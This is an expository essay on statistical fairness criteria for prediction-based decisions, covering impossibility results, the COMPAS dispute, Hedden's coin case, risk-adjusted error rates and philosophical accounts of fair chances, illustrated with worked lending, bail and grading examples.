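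Chouldechova used this result to explain the dispute about COMPAS, where being flagged as high risk takes the place of being approved. In her data on 6,150 Broward County defendants, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years, and COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity at the cut-offs in dispute. If the true positive rates had been equal as well, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times that for white defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who did reoffend, which raised the ratio towards the nearly twofold difference ProPublica reported. Given predictive parity, the base rates therefore account for much of the disparity, but this does not settle whether predictive parity was the right standard for COMPAS.

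Equal opportunity on its own does not conflict with predictive parity, as Garg and colleagues note, because it allows false positive rates to differ between groups. Suppose the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2, and precision and the true positive rate are both 0.8 in each group. The equation then gives false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.05. With 100 people in each group, the lender approves 40 repayers and 10 defaulters in the first group, and 16 repayers and 4 defaulters in the second.

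A calibrated score and a single threshold could produce these decisions. Everyone approved would have a score of 0.8, and everyone refused would have a score of 0.2 in the first group and 0.05 in the second. Groups with different base rates can therefore have equal true positive rates under a single threshold, but only if their scores are distributed in a particular way, which a lender has no reason to expect.

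Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result about scores instead of decisions. They show that a calibrated score can have the same average for qualified people in both groups, and the same average for unqualified people in both groups, only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The proof is short. Let x be the average score of unqualified people and y the average score of qualified people. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate p, so:

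(1 − p)x + py = p

Plotting x and y against each other gives a different straight line for each base rate. If both groups have the same x and the same y, the point (x, y) must lie on both lines, which cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that all three conditions can be nearly met only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result holds for any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

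A score can sometimes stay calibrated while equalising just one of the two averages. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) do this by making the score worse for the group that has the better one. They replace the scores of some randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. They prove that no calibrated method does better if the original scores cannot be improved, but they call the solution unsatisfactory, since few people would want a court or hospital to ignore what it knows about people picked at random.

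In the two-score example, even this would not work. Qualified people average 0.7 in A and 0.5 in B. If the lender discarded all its information about A and gave everyone there a score of 0.6, A's qualified members would still average 0.6, above B's 0.5. As long as the scores stay calibrated, the lender can equalise the averages only by learning more about B. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) similarly proposes collecting different amounts of information about different groups. For the same total amount of information, this produced fewer errors in both groups than withholding scores at random.

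The conflict also remains when calibration is weakened. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) require only that the average score differ from the base rate by the same amount in every group. A score could meet this requirement by giving everyone 5/6 in a group where the base rate is 2/3, and 1/2 in a group where it is 1/3. Both averages are too high by 1/6, so the score is not calibrated. Stewart and colleagues prove that a score meeting this requirement cannot also have equal averages across groups for both the qualified and the unqualified, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

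Despite these results about average scores, decisions made from a calibrated score can still satisfy equalized odds. Reich and Vijaykumar show which decisions can come from some calibrated score with a given cut-off. In each group, the share of approved people who are qualified must be at least the cut-off, and the share of refused people who are unqualified must be more than one minus the cut-off. Suppose the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4, and the lender has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. About 86 per cent of the approved people in the first group would repay, and 73 per cent in the second. Among the refused, 27 and 14 per cent would repay. If each person's score is the percentage for their group and decision, the scores are calibrated, and a threshold of 0.5 for everyone satisfies equalized odds. These decisions fail predictive parity, as Chouldechova's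 equation implies.

### How equalized odds narrows the approval gap

Equalized odds permits a perfect predictor, whose approval rates differ as much as the base rates do. When prediction is imperfect, equalized odds does not allow so large a difference. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, proves that it forces approval rates closer together than base rates. If both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives:

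gap in approval rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates

The term in brackets is 1 only if the lender makes no mistakes, and it is 0 if qualified people are no more likely to get a loan than unqualified people. For any lender that does better than chance but still makes mistakes, it lies between 0 and 1. When the original lender used coin tosses to satisfy equalized odds, both groups had a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.4. The gap in base rates was 30 percentage points, so the gap in approval rates was (0.8 − 0.4) × 30, or 12 points.

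McNamara also covers lenders that satisfy equalized odds only approximately. If each group's rates may be up to 5 per cent higher or lower than the overall rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the approval gap must be between about 6 and 18 points, well short of 30. The result also gives another explanation of why equalized odds and calibration conflict. If a lender approves each person with a probability equal to their score, calibration makes the approval gap equal to the gap in base rates, while equalized odds makes it smaller.

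People who support equalized odds because it lets decisions reflect real differences between groups are also accepting part of what demographic parity requires. The less accurate the lender's predictions are, the closer together the groups' approval rates have to be under equalized odds.

Equal opportunity does not have this consequence, because the false positive rates can differ. In the example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the lender satisfies equal opportunity while approving 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, which does not narrow the gap.

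## Whether a gap can arise when equal risks are treated equally

The second premise is that the gap remaining after conditioning on the true outcome is a difference in how the system treats the groups. Many audits assume this. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes a large body of research in which group differences in accuracy, sensitivity (the medical name for the true positive rate) and similar measures are treated as evidence of unfairness. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* (2025), on software that grades COVID-19 lung disease, counted a gap in true positive rates of more than 0.1 as a sign of bias, although it warned that the figure may depend on how common the disease is in each group. Camp (2025) reports in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* that some software toolkits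 even give users the rule that a model is fair only if the ratio between two groups' rates is between 80 and 125 per cent.

The lender whose applicants score either 0.8 or 0.3 would fail these tests. Its true positive rates are 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B, even though it gives the same decision to everyone with the same score. But its groups also have different base rates, so a defender of the premise could hope that the gap disappears when base rates are equal.

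### People far from the threshold

The explanation for such gaps comes from research on police searches. A common test for discrimination, the outcome test, compares how often searches of different groups find something. If searches of one group succeed less often, the police appear to be searching its members on weaker evidence.

Suppose the police search every driver whose chance of carrying drugs is above 10 per cent. In one group, every driver above that threshold has a 12 per cent chance, and in the other, every such driver has a 75 per cent chance, so searches succeed at those rates. The outcome test suggests discrimination against the first group, even though the police used the same threshold for everybody. Economists call the drivers at 75 per cent infra-marginal because they are so far above the threshold that a slightly stricter or looser one would not affect them. Such drivers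 largely determine the average success rate, but only drivers near the threshold can show where it is.

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) credits Ian Ayres with first discussing this problem, in his 2002 work on outcome tests of police practices. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel examined it in 2017 as a general problem for tests of discrimination, and Corbett-Davies and Goel brought it into the debate about algorithms in 2018. In their view, a fair system treats marginal cases the same in every group. In Hedden's example, the least promising woman predicted to succeed in a job should be exactly as promising as the least promising man predicted to succeed.

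The true positive rate has the same weakness as the success rate of searches. Suppose the two-score lender advertises in a wealthy district, and 80 more members of group B apply, all of them certain to repay and all approved. B's true positive rate rises from 16 of 40 to 96 of 120, which is 0.8, the same as A's. The lender now satisfies equal opportunity, but the earlier applicants from B get the same decisions as before, and the 24 who would have repaid but were refused still have no loans.

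Camp describes a more troubling version, in which a county has the same defendants as in the COMPAS data, except that the police also arrest many Black residents for minor offences. These extra defendants are low-risk, so COMPAS flags few of them. Suppose that before these arrests, COMPAS flagged 40 of 100 Black defendants who would not reoffend and 20 of 100 such white defendants. If the police arrest another 100 Black residents who would not reoffend, and COMPAS flags none of them, this discriminatory policing lowers the false positive rate for Black defendants to 40 of 200, the same as the white rate.

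### Hedden's coins

Hedden, a philosopher, constructs a case in which a gap arises although the base rates are equal and nobody could reasonably call the predictor unfair. Each person gets a random coin and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5, regardless of the room.

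Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

| | Room A, label 0.75 | Room A, label 0.125 | Room B, label 0.6 | Room B, label 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin lands heads | 9 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Prediction | Heads | Tails | Heads | Tails |

Ten of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rate is 0.5 in both. The predictor identifies nine of the ten in room A and six of the ten in room B, so its true positive rates are 0.9 and 0.6. Its false positive rates are 0.3 and 0.4. The predictor does worse in room B because all the coins there are close to fair and therefore hard to predict, while most of the coins in room A clearly favour one side.

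Hedden checks the predictor against eleven statistical criteria from the literature, including equal opportunity, demographic parity and predictive parity. It violates all of them except calibration, even though it uses the only relevant information, uses it in the same way for everyone, and can be expected to outperform any other predictor. A criterion that a perfectly fair predictor can violate is not necessary for fairness, so Hedden concludes that a violation neither constitutes nor entails unfairness in the algorithm.

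One objection is that the case is trivially fair because nothing depends on the predictions. Hedden answers that even if prizes were attached to them, nobody would do worse because of their room. The argument also works without coins. Suppose a calibrated algorithm predicts loan defaults from features that people acquired in an unjust society, and someone then divides those people at random between two rooms. The algorithm's error rates may differ between the rooms, and how people acquired their features may well be unjust, but the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

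Hedden limits the conclusion in several ways. It concerns whether a prediction is unfair to individuals because of their group, and leaves open whether someone uses the prediction unjustly. Race and sex, unlike rooms, are tied to a history of oppression and affect both people's features and their behavior. People also disagree about which features a real system should use, whereas in the coin example the labels are clearly the right feature. Real groups with equal base rates probably have fairly similar spreads of risk. A violation may still be some evidence of unfairness, and how strong that evidence is depends on what else is known about the population.

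A random division can easily produce very different rooms when each holds 20 people, but with 20,000 in each, the rooms would be almost identical and the gap would nearly vanish. A gap of 0.3 between large real groups therefore has some cause connected with the groups, though the coin example shows that the cause need not be in the predictor.

### When differences in risk guarantee a gap

Camp's result covers a more realistic case, in which base rates differ. It applies when the scores satisfy two conditions. First, a given score must mean the same probability of a positive outcome in both groups, and higher scores must mean higher probabilities. The scores don't have to be probabilities, so COMPAS's 1-to-10 scale is acceptable.

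The other condition is the monotone likelihood ratio property. It holds if the share of one group with a given score, divided by the share of the other group with that score, never falls as the score rises. The two-score example meets this condition because the ratio rises from 0.5 at a score of 0.3 (40 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B) to 3 at a score of 0.8 (60 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B).

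Camp proves that when both conditions hold, the group with the higher base rate has the higher true positive rate at every threshold that approves some applicants and refuses others. It also has the higher false positive rate and the higher approval rate. So a lender that applies any such threshold to everybody cannot satisfy equal opportunity.

The theorem also gives a minimum size for the disparities. At least one of the following must hold:

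- The refusal rate of qualified people in the lower group, divided by that in the higher group, is at least the ratio of the two base rates.
- The approval rate of unqualified people in the higher group, divided by that in the lower group, is at least the ratio of the groups' unqualified shares.

Both minimums hold in the two-score example. The lender refuses 60 per cent of qualified people in B and 20 per cent in A, a ratio of 3, which is above the minimum of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. It approves 30 per cent of unqualified people in A and about 7 per cent in B, a ratio of 4.5, which is also above the minimum of 1.5.

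The theorem does not cover Hedden's coins, because room A has both the lowest and the highest labels. If the two conditions hold and base rates are equal, the groups must have identical score distributions, so there is no gap. Hedden's gap arises because risk is spread more widely in one group than in the other, while Camp's arises because risk is generally higher in one group. The earlier example, with equal true positive rates despite base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, also fails to meet the second condition, so it does not contradict the theorem.

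An auditor can check whether real scores satisfy the conditions. Camp finds that COMPAS is approximately calibrated for Black and white defendants and that the ratio of their shares rises with the score. At the cut-off ProPublica used, both disparities exceed their minimums. Camp also cites Gaebler and Goel (2025), who found the property in predictive models for recidivism, loan approvals, police searches and law school admissions. In such settings the direction of the gap follows from the base rates, so an auditor who finds a gap in that direction learns little about whether the system used a different standard for one group.

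Camp concludes that these measures have little or no ability to quantify unfairness when risk distributions differ, but also warns against using the theorem to set an expected range for disparities or as an excuse not to check a system for harm. The warning is needed because the theorem takes the scores as given. A lender could satisfy both conditions with a score that leaves out easily available information about group B, and the proof would still apply.

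### Comparing groups at the same level of risk

If differences in the spread of risk cause a gap, an auditor can try to hold the spread fixed. Hegarty, Linn and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Assessing Algorithm Fairness Requires Adjustment for Risk Distribution Differences*. Their adjusted true positive rate estimates what a group's rate would be if its members' risks were distributed like those of a reference group. Epidemiologists similarly adjust death rates for age before comparing two towns.

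The auditor first estimates, for each group separately, what share of the people with a given score have the positive outcome. This share is the risk, *r*, and it equals the score only if the score is calibrated. The auditor then gives each person a weight, *w*, which is the share of the reference group at that level of risk divided by the share of the person's own group at that level. With R as the system's score and t as the threshold:

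adjusted true positive rate = E[w × r × 1(R > t)] / E[w × r]

If group A of the two-score lender is the reference, people in B with a score of 0.8 get a weight of 60 / 20, or 3, and people with a score of 0.3 get a weight of 40 / 80, or 0.5. After weighting, B counts as 60 people at 0.8, of whom 48 would repay, and 40 people at 0.3, of whom 12 would. B's adjusted true positive rate is 48 / (48 + 12), or 0.8. This equals A's rate, so the whole gap of 0.4 came from the difference between the groups' risk distributions.

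Now suppose the lender wrongly gives a score of 0.4 to ten of the 20 people in B who belong at 0.8, and refuses them, although eight of the ten would repay. B's ordinary true positive rate falls to 8 of 40, or 0.2. Its adjusted rate is 24 of 60, or 0.4, compared with 0.8 for A. The adjustment still leaves a gap of 0.4 because the lender now treats people with the same actual risk differently.

Hegarty and colleagues describe the aim as equal treatment for equal risk. They demonstrate the measure in numerical experiments that vary how scores relate to actual risk in each group. They also apply it to hospital data, using a model that predicts which inpatients will die within six months so that doctors can refer them for palliative care. Here, a raw gap could mean that the model underestimates some patients' risk, or only that one group contains more dying patients whose deaths were hard to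 predict from their records. The distinction matters to a hospital because recalibrating the model helps only in the first case.

The size of an adjusted gap depends on the reference group. If the auditor in the last example used B's spread of risk instead of A's, the adjusted rates would be 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, and the gap would be half as large. The method also works only if the groups' risks overlap. Nobody in Hedden's room A has a coin with the same label as anybody in room B, so no weights can make the rooms comparable.

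The auditor estimates risk from the system's own score, which creates a deeper problem. Two people in a group who have the same score count as equally risky, even if another fact would have shown that one was much more likely to repay. The adjustment can therefore remove a gap that exists because the lender knows less about one group. Whether it should remove that gap depends on what "qualified" means and on what the lender ought to know.

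### Qualification at the time of the decision

The philosopher David Gray Grant (2023) defends equalized odds against Hedden by redefining who counts as qualified. In the usual version, people count as qualified for a loan if they later repay it. Grant fixes qualification at the time of the decision, so that later luck cannot change it.

Some qualifications are categorical, meaning that a person either has them or lacks them. Examples include having committed a crime and already having a disease. Other qualifications are dispositional and concern how likely a person is to act in a certain way. Grant quotes the bank robber Willie Sutton, who wrote that he enjoyed robbing banks so much that a week or two later he would be looking for the next job. Someone like that is a high risk on the day of a bail hearing, even if an accident then prevents him from robbing anything.

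Qualification in the coin case is dispositional. If a person qualifies by having a coin that favours heads, there are 12 qualified people in room A and 10 in room B, and the predictor identifies all of them and rejects everyone whose coin favours tails. The true positive rate is 1 in both rooms and the false positive rate is 0, so Grant's version of equalized odds holds. The four people in room B who got heads with a coin labelled 0.4 were lucky, and the predictor made no mistake in rejecting them.

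Hedden's case also cannot be rebuilt with a categorical qualification, which each person either has or lacks. Every label would then be 0 or 1, and a predictor that used the labels would classify everyone correctly.

This answers Hedden, but it does little for the standard reading of a measured gap. An auditor of loans sees who repaid, and cannot see how likely each person was to repay on the day they applied. The two-score lender's 0.8 and 0.4 fit two quite different stories about group B:

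- Everyone's real chance of repaying equals their score. If qualifying means having a chance above one half, the lender approved all 20 qualified people in B and refused no one who qualified.
- Forty members of B were certain to repay and 60 were certain to default, but the lender's information could not separate them properly. It then refused 24 of the 40 qualified people.

The decisions and repayments are the same in both stories, so the ordinary true positive rate is also the same. But on Grant's version, group B's rate is 1 in the first story and 0.4 in the second. This problem does not arise when the qualification is categorical and an auditor can establish it, as in a medical diagnosis. The ordinary rate is then the right one for Grant's criterion.

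Grant thinks the second kind of story is common for disadvantaged groups. Social disadvantage tends to generate evidence that people lack a qualification, even when they have it. An employer may treat a prestigious university as a sign of ability, and a bank may treat wealth as a sign of reliability. Capable applicants who could not attend such a university, and reliable borrowers from poor families, then have more difficulty showing that they are qualified. Grant also notes that some accepted risk factors for reoffending measure what the COMPAS manual calls a person's "level of legitimate economic opportunity". A low-risk defendant with few opportunities will look riskier than one with many.

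Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness. It can occur even with calibrated scores, because evidence that is correct on average can still misrepresent many individuals. If half the applicants without savings default, a score of 0.5 for all of them is calibrated, but it makes the half who repay look doubtful.

A drawback of this defence is that a decision maker may be unable to tell whether it is meeting Grant's criterion, because that depends on facts about people that its evidence does not reveal. Grant accepts that we cannot then fully ensure procedural fairness. He cites the philosopher Holly Smith's argument that theories which judge an action only by the agent's own beliefs cannot explain why someone has a duty to gather evidence before acting. Similarly, if a lender were fair whenever it responded consistently to the data it had, it could make itself fair to group B by never learning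 anything about B's members.

Grant's restated criterion still conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. His examples support the judgement that unequal error rates are unfair, but he leaves a full account of why fairness requires equal rates to further work. He therefore shows that the coin case does not refute a version of equalized odds, but not yet that fairness requires that version.

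### Equal risk depends on what the lender asks

The role of missing information is easiest to see when the base rates are equal. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 would repay. The lender approves everyone with a score above 0.6. It has detailed records on A and can sort its members into good and bad prospects, but it has nothing useful on B and gives everyone there a score of 0.5:

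| | A, score 0.9 | A, score 0.1 | B, score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Would repay | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Decision | Approved | Refused | Refused |

The true positive rate is 45 of 50 in A, or 0.9, and 0 of 50 in B. The scores are calibrated in both groups and the threshold is the same. Nobody from B gets a loan, but the lender still meets the standard of equal treatment for equal risk.

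Now suppose the lender starts asking for rent receipts, and these sort group B as well as the existing records sort A. Fifty members of B move up to a 0.9 chance of repaying, and fifty move down to 0.1. The lender approves the first fifty, of whom 45 would repay, and B's true positive rate rises from 0 to 0.9. The applicants themselves have not changed. They were "equal risks" at 0.5 only because the lender lacked the information to tell them apart.

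This is a serious problem for anyone who dismisses a gap on the grounds that the lender treated equal risks equally, because choosing what information to collect is also part of how the lender treats people. A lender that wanted to exclude group B could drop the question about rent and still use the same threshold for everyone. The same outcome can also occur unintentionally. Patty and Penn, in an overview that connects algorithmic fairness with economic work on statistical discrimination, describe how information problems can lead rational decision makers to unfair outcomes even when they have no intent to discriminate.

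An investigator still cannot tell from the gap which explanation is right, because the true positive rates are 0.9 and 0 under both. Perhaps no question could have separated the members of group B who will repay from those who will not, because their repayments depend on events that have not happened yet. In that case the lender's 0.5 is the best possible estimate, and B resembles Hedden's room of nearly fair coins. To find out whether the lender is at fault, an investigator has to ask what other information was available, what it would have cost and why the lender did not collect it.

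Poor information about a group can produce a gap for or against its qualified members, depending on whether the group's average is above or below the threshold. If the threshold were 0.4, the lender would approve all 100 people in B, for a true positive rate of 1, and A's would still be 0.9. By this criterion, A's qualified applicants would be at a disadvantage, because the lender's better records on A would lead it to refuse five of them by mistake.

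Group membership may be the missing information. Hedden imagines coins without labels, all with a 0.1 chance of heads in room A and a 0.3 chance in room B. A predictor can be calibrated only by using the room. If fairness requires both calibration and ignoring the room, no predictor can be fair, and Hedden would rather give up the second requirement. People who believe a lender should never look at race would give up calibration instead, and would have to accept that the same score corresponds to different risks for different races. The two sides would therefore disagree about which applicants are equal risks.

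### The objection to unequal thresholds

When a lender closes a gap by using different thresholds, it gives people with the same score different decisions because of their group. The two-score lender, for example, would approve some applicants with a score of 0.3 from B but none from A. A refused applicant from A could fairly ask why someone with the same prospects got a loan. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure and are an incoherent standard. Long says that similar arguments apply to false negatives.

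The objection is strongest when a person's risk is also a measure of need. Camp gives the example of a medical screening programme whose designers insist on equal false negative rates. Suppose a hospital can screen 80 people, and the scores of 0.8 and 0.3 now mean the chance of having a disease. The hospital would naturally screen the 60 people in A and the 20 in B who have a score of 0.8, and find 64 cases. To equalise the true positive rates without screening more people, it would have to turn away about 19 people in A with an 80 per cent chance of disease and instead screen 19 people in B with a 30 per cent chance. Both rates would be about 0.54, and the hospital would find about ten fewer cases. It is hard to see how this would be fairer, unless the scores leave out something about group B.

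The case is less clear for loans and bail. A night in jail is just as unpleasant for a defendant with a low risk of reoffending as for one with a high risk, and an applicant with a score of 0.3 may need a loan as much as one with 0.8. Supporters of the criterion can also question what makes two cases alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparative accounts of fairness all say that like cases should be treated alike, but they disagree about which likenesses matter. A single threshold can give different decisions to two people who would both repay, because their scores differ, while separate thresholds for each group can give different decisions to two people with the same score. Both policies treat some like cases differently, although the lender has only the score when it decides and doesn't know who would repay.

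Others defend different treatment directly. Zhang (2022) argues that where courts use algorithms to assess defendants before trial, the most racially fair algorithm would lower Black defendants' risk scores. Zhang bases this on relational equality, the idea that justice requires people to stand as equals in society, and on the fact that the same burden can affect people differently. Zhang takes no position on whether courts should use such algorithms, and suggests that abolishing pretrial detention might be fairer still. Hedden mentions a narrower proposal by the legal scholar Aziz Huq to use different thresholds for Black and white people when the state decides on coercive measures, but only for less serious, non-violent crimes.

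These arguments support different thresholds for different groups, but not equal true positive rates. If detention does more damage to one group, the right threshold for that group depends on how much more damage it does. That threshold would equalize true positive rates only by coincidence, because the threshold that equalizes them depends on how risk is spread within the groups.

In some cases a decision maker can equalise the rates without using different rules for different groups. In Hedden's example, the predictor could call heads for everyone with a label of 0.6 or more and for a randomly chosen three quarters of the people with a label of 0.4, whichever room they are in. On average, it would then correctly call heads for three of the four people it had missed in room B, and both true positive rates would be 0.9. Nobody in room A is affected, because nobody there has a 0.4 coin, but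 the false positive rate in room B rises from 0.4 to 0.85. This approach would not help the two-score lender. If applicants with the same score had the same chance of a loan in both groups, the true positive rates would be equal only if that chance was also the same at 0.8 as at 0.3, so the lender would have to ignore the scores.

Reich and Vijaykumar, in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, change the score instead. Their algorithm seeks the most accurate calibrated score that minimizes the difference in error rates at a single threshold. Applied to COMPAS, it eliminated the disparities while preserving calibration. In a lending application, it produced more profit than leaving out sensitive features, and creditworthy people were more likely to get loans. People with the same new score get the same decision, which meets the objection as literally stated. But the new score may group together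 people whom the old one distinguished, so the method also changes who counts as an equal risk.

Hedden's position allows different thresholds for different groups. Hedden distinguishes the fairness of a prediction from the justice of what people do with it, and lists group-specific thresholds, along with reparations and tax changes, among the possible responses to an unjust society. Hedden compares this to a city that charges drivers to reduce traffic and cuts income tax for poorer people, instead of designing the charge to solve both problems. On this view, a lender or a government may have good reason to lower the threshold for group B. How far to lower it would depend on how much the extra loans help and how much harm the extra defaults do, and the threshold that equalizes the two true positive rates would have no special importance.

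## Whether a group's true positive rate is a qualified person's chance

Suppose an algorithm grades 606 exam papers, half of them by Buddhist students and half by Muslim students. Each paper truly deserves either an A or a B, and a perfectly accurate test later shows which. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, adapt this case from Robert Long and give the following results:

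| | Buddhist, deserves A | Buddhist, deserves B | Muslim, deserves A | Muslim, deserves B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded A | 2 | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| Graded B | 100 | 200 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 102 | 201 | 201 | 102 |

For each religion, two thirds of the A grades and two thirds of the B grades are correct. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhists who deserve an A get one, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims. If a group's true positive rate is its qualified members' chance, as in the third premise, a Buddhist who writes an A paper has a 2 per cent chance of an A, and a Muslim who writes one has a chance of more than 99 per cent.

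Loi and colleagues think both facts bear on whether the grading is fair. The grades are equally reliable for the two religions, but the mistakes affect the two groups very differently, and a critic could object to a difference in either reliability or mistakes. Loi and colleagues conclude that statistics can't determine which fact matters more, and that the answer depends on what morally justifies unequal results.

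They also call the algorithm a significant improvement on an uninformed guess. It gets 202 of the 303 papers in each group right, but giving every Buddhist a B and every Muslim an A would get 201 right. The grades therefore give almost no information about a paper beyond its author's religion, and a Buddhist student could object to that without mentioning true positive rates.

### Filbert's complaint

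Long's original case, in *Fairness in machine learning*, uses two discussion sections of one course instead of two religions. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 Bs in Section 2, four of them wrongly. A B is therefore correct 80 per cent of the time in either section. But 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A in Section 1 don't get one, compared with 4 of the 10 in Section 2. One of those four, Filbert, complains that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

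Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher grades both sections in the same way and a B is wrong 20 per cent of the time in each. Long argues more generally that if a group's higher error rate gives its members no reason to prefer belonging to the other group, they have no complaint based on that rate, so the difference in rates is not enough to make the procedure unfair to them. In a variation, the teacher grades Section 1 a little more harshly and gives 12 Bs there, three of them wrongly. The error rate for deserving students is still lower in Section 1, at 15 per cent against 40 in Section 2, but Filbert should now prefer Section 2.

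The figure of 20 per cent is the weaker part of this reply. It is the probability that a B is wrong, so it applies to someone who already has a B. Filbert is asking how likely a student who writes an A paper is to get a B, which is a different question. The teacher's A grades are not equally reliable either. Long's numbers imply that 18 of 20 are correct in Section 1 and only 6 of 10 in Section 2. (The version with two religions doesn't have this problem.)

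The stronger part is that the teacher would have given Filbert's paper the same grade in either section. If that is true, the difference in error rates must come from differences between the papers. Perhaps more of the A papers in Section 2 were borderline. Moving to Section 1 would have changed Filbert's classmates but not his grade, so the 40 per cent was not his own risk.

Loi and colleagues answer that Long's sections, like the rooms in Hedden's coin case, are not socially salient groups, which affect how people deal with one another in many areas of life. The fact that a fair procedure can have unequal error rates for two sections therefore doesn't imply that a fair procedure can have unequal rates for two religions. The reasoning is valid, but it concerns the importance of the group, not Filbert's chances. If a Buddhist student's paper would have received the same grade if a Muslim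 had written it, the 2 per cent is not that student's own chance, however much religion matters in society.

Long suggests that the idea of equal chances is borrowed from lotteries. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but have only 120 places. Drawing lots gives each of these 150 people the same 20 per cent risk of being left out (Long's text says 25 per cent, but 30 out of 150 is 20). Here the rate for each group corresponds to the risk for each person, because the organisers know who qualifies and choose among them at random. If they have to guess people's heights from their stride length, they don't know who qualifies and aren't choosing at random.

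### Equal claims and equal chances

In 2022 the philosopher Sune Holm used the idea of a lottery to defend criteria such as equal opportunity. His argument starts from John Broome's theory of fairness, which Castro summarises in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*. A person has a claim to a good, in Broome's sense, if there is a reason to give it to them that rests on a duty owed to them. Need or a debt of gratitude can ground a claim. Fairness requires that claims be satisfied in proportion to their strength.

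This is sometimes impossible without waste. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only way to satisfy both equally is to give it to neither. Broome's solution is a lottery. One patient still goes without, but both had an equal chance, which partly satisfies the demand of fairness.

Holm's main example is an algorithm that helps family doctors decide which patients to refer to a specialist for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Patients who have the disease have equal claims to a referral, but the doctor can't satisfy all of these claims because the algorithm can't identify every such patient. Holm concludes that these patients are owed equal chances of referral. He thinks equal false negative rates, which are equivalent to equal true positive rates, provide those chances. He also argues that people's claims depend on their actual condition rather than on a prediction about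 it, which favours equal error rates over predictive parity.

Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, accept for the sake of argument that people with equal claims are owed equal chances, but deny that equal true positive rates provide them. A true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the algorithm selects. Most of these algorithms always give the same answer for the same data, so a patient with a given record is certain to be referred or certain not to be. If the algorithm refers 80 of every 100 patients with the disease in each group, then 80 have a chance of 1, 20 have a chance of 0, and nobody has a chance of 0.8. Adding randomness doesn't ensure equal chances, because people in a group can still have very different chances that average to the same rate.

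Holm could reply that a chance need not be a physical fact about the algorithm. Someone who knows only that a patient has the disease should give a referral a probability of 0.8. But the same would be true if the doctor went through each group's patients in alphabetical order and stopped after referring 80 per cent of those with the disease. The groups' true positive rates would be equal, but a patient called Young would have no chance of a referral. Broome's lottery is fair because of what it gives each patient, and a probability that only reflects an observer's ignorance doesn't give the patient anything.

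Castro and Loi themselves suggest a weaker version, in which the people with equal chances are "statistical individuals" like the average American. Loi and colleagues similarly compare "generic" members of two groups. Loi and colleagues think it is unfair if courts convict 30 per cent of innocent Black men and 20 per cent of innocent white men, at least until someone gives a good justification. They think it is still unfair if something other than race causes the difference, provided that the cause has a stable connection with race that is not a coincidence.

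This may well be a good reason to object to the courts, but it concerns an inequality between groups. Loi and colleagues do not claim that each innocent Black man faced a 30 per cent risk. They say that Broome's requirement of equal individual chances is far stronger than equal error rates, and they base their own view on the group comparison.

### Why a person was refused

Castro tries to keep Broome's theory while giving up the link between rates and chances. A kidney lottery can be fair even if its result is fully determined before the draw, so that every patient's chance is 0 or 1. In a fair lottery, no patient who lost would have won by being friends with the hospital staff, whereas in a rigged one some would have. The lottery's fairness depends on whether the outcome was affected by something that gives nobody a claim to the kidney.

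Castro applies this idea to algorithms using counterfactual fairness, a test that Matt Kusner and colleagues developed. In Castro's example, a law school predicts applicants' first-year grade averages from their university grades and their scores on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. It admits applicants whose predicted average is above 3.7. A white man with a university grade average of 3.5 and an LSAT score of 150 has a predicted first-year average of 3.8, so the school admits him. The school then uses a model of how race and sex affect grades and test scores to estimate how a Black woman with the same ability and conscientiousness would have done. Her estimated university grade average is 3.0 and her estimated LSAT score is 145, which give a predicted first-year average of 3.5. The school would have rejected her, so the system is unfair.

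This test concerns individual applicants, as Broome's theory requires, but it is much harder to carry out than comparing rates. Ability and conscientiousness don't appear in the school's files, and the result is reliable only if the causal model is accurate. Castro also has to assume that nothing else gives an applicant a claim to a place, and says this is a simplification.

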